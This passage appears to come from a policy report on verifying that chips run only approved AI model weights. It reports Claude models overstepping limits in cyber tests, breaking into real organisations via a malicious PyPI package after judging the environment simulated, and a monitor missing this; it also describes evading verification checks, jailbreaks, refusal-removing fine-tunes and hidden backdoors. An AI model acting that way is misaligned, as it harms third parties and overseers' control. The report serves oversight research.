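The activation version of DiFR compresses the activations differently and detected 4-bit quantization in two tokens. But matching activations show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. An operator could pass by generating text with a forbidden derivative and then running it through the approved model. The extra cost of running both models would deter a provider trying to save money, but not one trying to evade an allowlist. The token version detects this evasion, so the authority should use both versions.

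The rounding floor is easy to see in these experiments. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted honest answers from two types of GPU running Qwen3-30B-A3B, the token test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It could when the service and verifier used the same hardware and software. One widely used software library produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory, so the researchers had to decide whether to count it as honest, and they left it out.

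Several groups are trying to lower the floor or remove it:

- The RepOps library, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, fixes the order of additions so that different chips give identical bits.
- *EigenAI* (2026) aims for bit-identical answers, so that a verifier can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are equal.
- *LLM-42* (2026) lets a service generate text at normal speed, rechecks the tokens in a fixed order, and releases only those that pass.
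- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so that an auditor doesn't need the same GPU.
- *TAO* (2025) accepts that chips differ and sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation.

The biggest gap in the evidence is fine-tuning. Neither the TOPLOC nor the DiFR experiments included a lightly fine-tuned model or an adapter, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be significantly harder to detect than a change of model. The rank-based test offers some hope, since it could detect an adapter after about 16 steps from text alone. But removing refusals can take only a few dozen examples, and an authority would need to measure whether a change that small produces differences larger than those caused by rounding.

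### Proving that an answer came from the approved weights

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check an answer without having the weights or repeating the computation. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. To check that C is the product of two matrices A and B, for example, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 69 billion steps by the standard method, and the check about 50 million. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind:

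1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash.
2. The operator runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, which leaves no room for differences in rounding.
3. The operator's software turns the run into a huge set of equations linking the prompt, the weights and the answer.
4. The operator proves that the equations hold by answering random challenges that only a correct run could satisfy, except with negligible probability.

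A proof that an answer came from the approved weights covers fine-tuning, adapters and quantization without a separate test for each. If a derivative gives an answer that the approved weights would not have given, the operator can't produce this proof.

The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to produce a proof, which has fallen quickly. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof of a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B that took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. The proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. It is 135 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open-weight model, so an authority could put the commitment on its list.

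Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve also keeps the weights secret, and it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and doesn't cover random sampling, while Sable covers the whole answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial services in which the work depends only on the weights a request uses. It would still need about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or roughly 90 terabytes for Kimi K3.

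The whole-number version is in effect another quantized model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the 16-bit original's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions, although its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An authority would have to test and approve the whole-number version itself. It would also have to demand a proof with every answer, or wait until the operator had sent its answers before choosing which to check, because a proof for one answer is no evidence about the next.

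### Choosing a test

The published experiments cover the relevant kinds of change unevenly:

| Test | What the verifier needs | Fine-tuning all weights | Adapter | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers, and reference weights or an official service | Often caught after 42 steps | Not reported | Good at 4 and 8 bits, weak at 16 |
| Rank-based test | Answers and reference weights | Not reported | Caught after about 16 steps | Partial at 4 bits, poor at 8 |
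| TOPLOC | Activations and reference weights | Not reported | Not reported | Small margin at 8 bits |
| DiFR | Answers and seeds, or activations, and reference weights | Not reported | Not reported | Very good at 4 bits |
| Sable | A proof from the operator | Covered by design | Covered by design | Covered by design |

A regulator that has the reference weights should re-run logged answers if the operator supplies the logs and seeds. If the operator refuses, the rank-based test is the best substitute because it uses ordinary prompts and can detect adapters. If the developer won't share the weights, a proof can replace the reference copy, but the computation it requires would be hard to justify for routine traffic.

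Re-running is a much stronger check when the regulator has access to the hardware. The regulator can record the requests itself, so the operator can't leave any out, and it can require the same chips and a fixed order of operations. It could then compare activations bit for bit, with no allowance for rounding. It should still hash the weights in memory, since an operator could keep a second model ready for requests that bypass the recorder.

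A regulator with access only to the service's interface can combine KBF with model equality testing, and track token probabilities if the service returns them. A failed test would justify an inspection. A pass would make it unlikely that the service had swapped in a quite different model, but would be only weak evidence against a small adapter that changes the answers to a few dangerous requests.

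## What unmodified approved weights can be made to do

Suppose that every check described so far works perfectly. Each chip loads exactly the approved weights, and nobody can add an adapter or alter the running model. The authority has still fixed only part of what determines an answer, because a language model computes

p(answer | weights, context)

A model's weights and its context together determine the probability of each possible answer. The context is everything the model receives as input: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, worked examples, retrieved documents and the results of any tools. The surrounding software controls what goes into the context and what happens to the answer, such as whether a person reads it or a computer runs it as a command.

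An authority can test only a tiny share of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. How well the results generalize to untested prompts depends on how much a prompt can change what a model does.

### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can compute, if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a very simple language, with instructions for moving along two tapes of zeros and ones, writing a digit, jumping to another instruction and halting. For example, this program flips a digit:

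1. If the current digit is 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer's weights contain general rules for carrying out instructions in the prompt. The transformer records each step as text and uses that record to work out the next one. The weights therefore act like a processor, and the prompt like the software running on it. A hash of the weights identifies the processor but not the software.

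However, Qiu and colleagues designed these weights by hand, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited room for intermediate steps. A trained model rounds its numbers, has a limited context and makes mistakes. The proof refutes any general argument that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour, but it doesn't show that the right prompt can make Kimi K3 do any task.

Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that even random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions when given a suitable soft prompt. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that goes into the model in place of words. In this construction, the prompt, rather than the weights, contains everything specific to the task. If a chip accepted soft prompts, its owner would have another way to pass off learned numbers as ordinary data, which is one more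 reason for approved code to accept only text.

Text prompts are more limited. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers by text prompts of manageable length. They say this is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' result, which concerns a specially constructed transformer.

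They also proved that deciding whether some prompt of manageable length can make a given model perform a given task is NP-complete. Like proving two models equivalent, this is intractable in general unless P = NP, so an authority shouldn't expect a procedure that can certify any model as free of dangerous prompts. This hardness gives little protection against misuse, because it concerns worst cases and an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

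### How long a harmful prompt needs to be

Developers usually make harmful behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculated how much text is enough to bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the bad component's share before anyone enters a prompt. Suppose that each sentence of the prompt fits the bad component better than the good one by an average factor of e^β. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad component have risen from roughly α to roughly αe^(βn). Wolf and colleagues proved that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, can bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1:

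n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Their experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With log(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 4.5 sentences. Raising log(1/α) to 30 makes the bad component about 160,000 times rarer initially, but only increases the length to 6.9 sentences.

The formula gives a prompt length sufficient to produce bad behaviour. It doesn't limit how far prompting can raise the probability of that behaviour, and it doesn't guarantee that an attack will work if α is zero. But nobody knows how to confirm that training has reduced α to zero.

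The mixture is also a simplification, because real models don't consist of separate good and bad components. Wolf and colleagues therefore used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. In a test of disagreeable behaviour, the ordinary model began to misbehave after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. These figures come from an old model and a mild form of misbehaviour, so they are a poor guide to how well a newer model would resist requests about weapons. The logarithm in the formula is more informative, because it suggests that making a behaviour much rarer only slightly increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs.

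### What prompting can't do

Fine-tuning can teach a model things that prompting can't. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefixes, which are soft prompts added at every layer. Any text prompt can be rewritten as a prefix, so the limits of prefixes also apply to text prompts.

Within one attention layer, a prefix draws some attention to itself and leaves the rest divided as before. If a model divides its attention among three words in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%, a prefix that takes half of it leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. The layer's output changes from t to

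t′ = av + (1 − a)t

where a is the share of attention the prefix takes and v is the prefix's own contribution. A prefix can thus push the output in some direction, but it can't make the layer attend more to the third word than to the first. Fine-tuning can.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer they had trained to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After they fine-tuned all its weights to sort in descending order, it succeeded 85% of the time. When they instead trained a prefix for the same purpose, it never succeeded.

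Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skills. In a small model trained on four tasks, including sorting in both directions, a prefix could make the model perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a new task that combined sorting with adding one to each number, but only 1% on a task that required counting.

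It is less clear how strictly the limit applies to large models. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the limit holds only within a single layer, since a prefix in a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in language models, although the prefixes still performed badly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian theory and also concludes that some tasks require changing the weights.

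So prompting probably selects and combines abilities that a model already has, and seldom adds a new one. This gives an authority only limited reassurance, because large models learn a great deal in training, and even fine-tuning gpt-oss mostly brought out ability it already had. A prompt can bring out much of the same ability if it gets past the model's refusals. Nearly half of the jailbreak prompts that Kaya gave the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B did so. Larger and newer models may resist better, but the authority would have to measure how often jailbreaks succeed on each one.

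### Approved parts, unapproved results

Computer security has a close precedent in return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham described in 2007. Many systems run only approved code. An attacker who finds a suitable flaw in an approved program can get around this by making the processor run fragments of the program in an order its author never intended. With enough fragments to choose from, the attacker can perform any computation. Every instruction comes from an approved file, so a hash of the file still matches.

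Prompting a model is easier in one respect, because it is the normal way to use a model and requires no flaw. Petrov and colleagues note that a transformer doesn't separate the operator's instructions from the user's input or from its own answer, since they all form one sequence of tokens. A web page that the model retrieves can therefore act as an instruction, even if the operator and the user are both honest.

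People can also misuse approved models by combining them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies tasks that have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. Without being jailbroken, a capable model that refuses harmful requests will still do the difficult part, and a weaker model that refuses less reliably can do the harmful part.

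Jones and colleagues tested whether models could write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 tasks and GPT-4 as the judge. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time because it lacked the skill. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. These models are old and GPT-4 may have misjudged some programs, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. Success also tended to rise as either model in a pair became more capable.

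This undermines approving models one at a time. A list of 50 models contains 1,225 pairs, and approving a 51st adds 50 more. The weaker model in a pair may not need approval if it is small enough to run on a home computer outside the scheme.

### Unmodified models in real systems

The surrounding system can matter as much as the prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and a detailed assessment. In each test, the model had to find a hidden string on a fictional target. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

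Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded the systems were real.

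Nobody had tampered with the weights. If an authority had approved these models, a hash check would have passed every time.

Anthropic puts part of the blame on the misconfiguration and part on the models. It judged that they had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The simulation was designed to invite this behaviour, so these rates don't indicate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

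Context changed some models' behaviour much more than others'. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similar hints that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. Someone running an open-weight model can also give it internet access, and can leave out the filters.

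### Triggers planted before approval

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger, like the one Betley and colleagues trained into a model. If someone plants one before the authority tests the model, the authority may approve the compromised file, and every chip will check that it has loaded exactly that file.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, are infeasible to detect. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans, and the seller keeps a secret way to get any application approved by slightly altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

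They gave two kinds of proof. One applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The backdoored model checks whether fine details of the input encode a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. As long as the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which its answer differs from the clean version's. This guarantee doesn't cover an examiner who can read the weights.

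The other proof does cover such an examiner, even one who has the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training method exactly but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But this proof applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. It doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model.

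Removing a backdoor without finding it is also difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. Another version of the backdoor relies on tampering with the random numbers used in training. A verifier could prevent this by supplying the numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them, but an authority can't do that for a finished model.

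*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for one common type of backdoor, in which the attacker plants a trigger only by labelling training examples. If m labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with m such examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this, as no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

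However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an authority examining a new model normally has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer does.

Practical detection methods are still too weak to rely on when deciding which models to admit. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a trigger in Phi-2 in less than six minutes by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's. The experiment shows that a hidden change can be very small, but the trigger produced only a harmless marker word, so it doesn't show that such a change could cause complex harmful behaviour.

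Tanveer also built a scanner and ran it on the same 22 models used to develop it. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". The results can help an investigator decide where to look first, but an authority that required a clean verdict would have approved none of the 22 models.

Comparing a model with a trusted earlier copy makes such changes much easier to find. This helps if an intruder altered the file after the developer finished it, but not if the developer's own release is compromised, and a rule that admits only original releases would accept that release. With an exact list, however, nobody can plant a trigger after approval without changing the hash, and if someone discovers a trigger later, removing one entry blocks the model on every chip with an up-to-date list.

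### Approving the whole serving system

The natural response to these problems is to approve more than the weights. A list entry could also include hashes of the standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and answers, the software that connects them, and the settings for tools and network access. The chip or a remote server would then verify the whole combination with the same kind of attestation used for weights, so the check would fail if an operator removed a filter.

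Filters seem worth including. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and a filter for autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The authority would therefore have to test each filter and monitor as carefully as the model.

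Network settings matter at least as much, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Attesting only the software on the model's own server would probably have missed this fault, because it was in the surrounding environment.

Standing instructions add less protection. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, the length of text enough to overcome them grows only in proportion to the length of the instructions, and in their experiment a default instruction delayed misbehaviour by about one sentence. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one also helps only a little, raising the sufficient length by (log n)/β sentences, or about 0.9 sentences for 100 answers when β = 5.

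No list can include users' requests or the web pages a model will retrieve, because they don't exist yet. Filters have to check them as they arrive, and if someone splits a task among several services, each filter may receive only a harmless-looking part. Detecting this requires people to look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Attestation could show that a service runs approved logging software, but people would still have to read the logs.

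How much all this adds depends on who runs the machine:

| Operator | What attesting the whole system adds |
|---|---|
| A company that wants to prove it is following the rules | Evidence for customers and regulators that its filters are running |
| A careless company | Protection against missing filters and, if the check covers them, wrong network settings |
| A hostile owner of a restricted chip | An obstacle, as long as the hardware resists attack and the chip runs only approved code |
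| Anyone with an unrestricted chip | Nothing |

Requiring operators to run approved systems exactly as supplied would mainly burden honest users of open-weight models. The hospital, for example, couldn't reword its own instructions for writing discharge summaries or connect the model to its records. An authority could reduce this burden by requiring the supplied filters and network limits but letting operators write their own instructions. Instructions seem to provide the least protection, and they are what honest operators most often need to change.

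## Deciding which modified models to approve

The hospital that fine-tuned a model on clinical notes can't run it on restricted chips until the authority approves the new weights. If the authority never approves derivatives, people with ordinary reasons to modify models will avoid those chips. If it approves them carelessly, someone will get a model without safeguards onto the list, and every restricted chip will run it.

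The authority could approve single files, kinds of change, training runs, or anything that passes a fixed test.

| Rule | What the applicant submits | What the verifier checks | How a harmful model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each file | The file and a description of the changes | Behaviour in tests, with experts following up odd results | It misbehaves only on prompts nobody tried |
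| Approve a kind of change | The parent's hash, the tool and its settings | That the approved tool turns the approved parent into this file | The parent's maker designed it to turn harmful once converted |
| Approve the training | The parent's hash, the data, the code and the random seeds | The data and code, and that rerunning them gives these weights | Harmless-looking data damages the safeguards |
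| Approve whatever passes a fixed test | The file | Automatic scores | The applicant trained the model to pass, or kept submitting versions until one did |

A useful trial for each rule is the cheapest dangerous change, a fine-tune on a few dozen examples that removes a model's refusals.

### Testing the finished model

Individual review and a fixed test should both catch that fine-tune, as long as they include harmful requests. If the parent complies with 5% of 1,000 such requests and the derivative with 60%, nobody needs statistics. Slightly weakened safeguards are harder to detect. For a rise from 5% to 7%,

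z = (0.07 − 0.05) / √(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 1.9

which just misses the usual standard for significance, so the authority would need several thousand prompts.

A fixed test gives every model the same questions, so it can't follow up on a strange answer as a human reviewer can. An applicant who learns the questions can train a model to pass, so the authority has to keep them secret. Applicants can also submit repeatedly. If each harmful version has an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 submissions give a 51% chance that at least one gets through. The authority should therefore limit attempts and have a person examine any further submission from an applicant who has failed. Both the test and the reviewer would probably miss behavior that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

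### Approving a kind of change

Quantization suits this rule best. A tool with fixed settings should always produce the same file from a given parent model, so the authority can run the tool itself and add the result to the allowlist. The refusal-removing fine-tune does not qualify, because no approved tool would produce it from the approved parent.

The main danger is a parent model built to behave differently once converted, like Dardini and colleagues' translation models. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the same effect with GGUF, a family of formats used by popular tools for running models. In its tests on insecure code, the full-precision and converted versions differed by 88.7 percentage points. The authority would therefore have to test each converted file, which is manageable because a tool offers a limited number of formats.

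Fine-tuning can produce an unlimited number of models, since each dataset gives a different one. If the authority approved all small adapters as a class, it would approve the adapter that removes refusals along with the hospital's.

### Europe's one-third guide

The European Union already sorts modifications by size, though for a different purpose. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and summarising its training data. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of that, the guidelines ask whether

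computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the Act classes that model as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

The refusal-removing fine-tune is far below this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so for a change that retrains every weight, comparing token counts is enough. Llama 2's developers trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 667 billion. Even CodeLlama's 500 billion additional tokens are below that. One hundred examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times, come to 500,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

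The guidelines were meant to decide who has to do the paperwork, not to filter out dangerous models, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the guidelines. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold exempts most developers, and that those who cross it need to document only their own changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act's July 2026 amendments, lists no change to the one-third guide. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

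The guidelines aren't binding, and their underlying criterion mentions systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that a derivative with its refusals removed qualifies despite the tiny amount of training. Without such a ruling, the original developer of an open-weight model may be responsible for a derivative it has never heard of. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, infers that below the threshold, responsibility stays with the original provider unless the modifier releases the model under its own name or trademark.

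A study for the Commission's research centre considered measuring behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, recommend scoring both models on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

If the original model scores 6, 5, 7 and 4 on four abilities, a mathematics fine-tune that raises one score by 2 gives d = 2. Removing the model's refusals may leave all four scores unchanged, giving d = 0, so the more dangerous model looks less new. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities too, but leave to future work these measurements, which an allowlist would need before it could rely on d.

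### Approving the training

Rerunning a small fine-tune is cheap. Even the attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would cost only about $100 each to repeat. But the results may not match exactly, because different types of GPU can produce different weights from the same data order and random seed, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The authority can avoid this problem by doing the training itself and approving the resulting file.

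For longer runs, the developer could save hashed snapshots of the weights during training, in what *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls a training transcript. The verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments between snapshots. But a dishonest developer could join the records of two runs. If only one of 1,000 segments contains the false join, rerunning 50 has a 5% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues suggest also applying checks that need little compute to every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights or testing whether the model has memorized data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tested these checks only to a limited extent. Baker and colleagues also warn that the developer's code might copy in prepared weights while appearing to train, which is a good reason for the authority to supply the code.

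Judging the training data is harder than repeating the training. A reviewer would notice a few dozen examples of a model complying with dangerous requests if the dataset contained nothing else, but could easily miss them among a million records. Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a model trained on approved data still needs its behaviour tested.

### Plans approved in advance

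The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for future changes. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The agency reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. The December 2024 edition of the guidance divides the method for making changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive reports.

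The hospital's model would fit this scheme well. The hospital might plan to retrain it every three months on new clinical notes, using the same code each time, and to release a new version only if its summaries remain accurate and it refuses at least as many harmful requests as before. The plan would not cover a change that removes the refusals.

Somebody still has to sign each new version so that the chips accept it. If the hospital holds the signing key, anyone who steals it can approve any model. If the authority signs, it can check the hospital's test results first, which seems worth the small delay.

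Such plans suit an identifiable organisation with a narrow product, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single intended purpose. They also know of no way to bound in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. An authority could approve the hospital's plan because the model is tested after every retraining, but it couldn't responsibly approve a plan that allowed up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on any data.

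### Signed records from parent to derivative

A workload certificate is a statement, signed by the hardware, about a computation that a chip has carried out. O'Gara and colleagues describe certificates covering the amount of computing, whether the job was AI training, and details such as whether a dataset contained high-risk material. For an allowlist, the useful certificates would form a chain:

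1. This parent, data and code produced this derivative.
2. This derivative got this score on these tests.
3. This derivative produced this answer to this prompt.

Each entry identifies the model's files by their hashes, so nobody can transfer a good score to a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind. A trusted execution environment quantizes a model and signs a record linking the hashes of the original and quantized versions. Another session runs the tests and signs the result, and both records go into a public log. When a user sends a prompt, the system checks that the model's hash matches the log before answering.

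Their design is too permissive for an allowlist in one respect: it lets a developer test the quantized copy and deploy the full-precision parent, on the grounds that the test result is a valid approximation. It wouldn't be for models like Egashira and colleagues'. For adapters, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes one digest for the base model and adapter together, so replacing either would change the digest.

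Developers might also hide the certificates for some training runs. Baker and colleagues propose that chips securely count the certificates they issue, or that developers account for all their chips' time. Hidden runs matter less for an allowlist than for a treaty limiting training, because restricted chips would not run the resulting model unless it was approved. A developer with no certificate would face a fuller examination, perhaps including a lineage test to identify the parent model.

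Hardware is again the weak point. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that certificates based on existing trusted execution environments could be deployed fairly quickly, but would probably not be secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. Certificates for individual answers are further from deployment. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor selling them directly and rated them as requiring research and development.

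### Testing a model without handing it over

The hospital may not want to share its weights, since the model could have memorised details about patients, and the authority doesn't want the hospital to see its test questions. A trusted execution environment can protect both the weights and the questions.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Google and the evaluators first checked a signed measurement of the software on an isolated machine with an H100 GPU. Google then supplied the weights and the evaluators supplied the prompts, both encrypted in transit. The design calls for both sides to approve the code before it runs and lets them choose who receives the result. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing at under 5%.

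The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. The evaluators couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators accepted this, but an authority examining a hostile developer's model shouldn't. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck had shifted from computing to the human work of legal agreements and code review.

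If the derivative's weights are public, the authority can download the file and test it privately on its own machines. Whether or not the weights are public, the record should include the file's hash. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that evaluations today can't give high confidence that the tester had the right model, or that nobody changed it afterwards. Attestation could fix both problems, but it can't improve the tests themselves, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages.

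### How many files the authority would have to test

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article on the European guidelines, cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. If we assume, as an illustration, that each has 500 derivatives whose makers want approval this year, there would be about 100,000 files to consider.

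Suppose also that each test uses 10,000 prompts at 500 tokens apiece, counting the answers, for a total of 5 million tokens. Schnabl and colleagues paid $0.12 per 100,000 tokens to run an 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary GPU, and $5.80 in their prototype, which ran on main processors. At those prices:

| | Per file | 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | $6 | $600,000 |
| Schnabl and colleagues' prototype | $290 | $29 million |

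Larger models would cost more to check. Trusted execution on a GPU should remove most of the difference between the two rows. Staff would be the bigger expense. Two hours of staff time per file would total 200,000 hours, which is a year's work for 125 people at 1,600 hours each.

Errors also add up when the authority tests many models. Suppose it tests 100,000, of which 1% are harmful, and the test catches 95% of the harmful models but wrongly fails 2% of the harmless ones. The authority would refuse 950 harmful models and 1,980 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. It would also approve 50 harmful models, any one of which would be enough for a malicious user.

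### Stricter rules for more capable models

The authority could reduce its workload by sorting derivatives by their parent model's capabilities and exempting some from review. It would have to test the parent with its refusals removed, because an exemption would also cover derivatives that refuse nothing. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in roughly this way. Such a test might cost a million dollars for a large model, but the authority would need only one per parent.

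| The parent with its refusals removed | Rule for derivatives |
|---|---|
| Not dangerous | No approval needed for small changes |
| Could give limited help with serious harm | Automatic tests, with people checking a random sample |
| Could give substantial help with serious harm | Individual review, or a plan approved in advance |

A compute threshold makes more sense in the top row, where the parent model is harmless even without refusals, than as a general rule. The remaining worry there is that someone will add a dangerous ability, which usually takes more training than removing refusals. A threshold of one third of the parent's training compute would still be much too high, because nobody has shown that restoring missing knowledge takes anywhere near that much.

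Risk also depends on how people use a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that an AI system can move into a higher legal risk category when someone applies it in a new area. This can happen without any change to the weights, so a chip that checks only hashes would not detect it.

### Expiry and revocation

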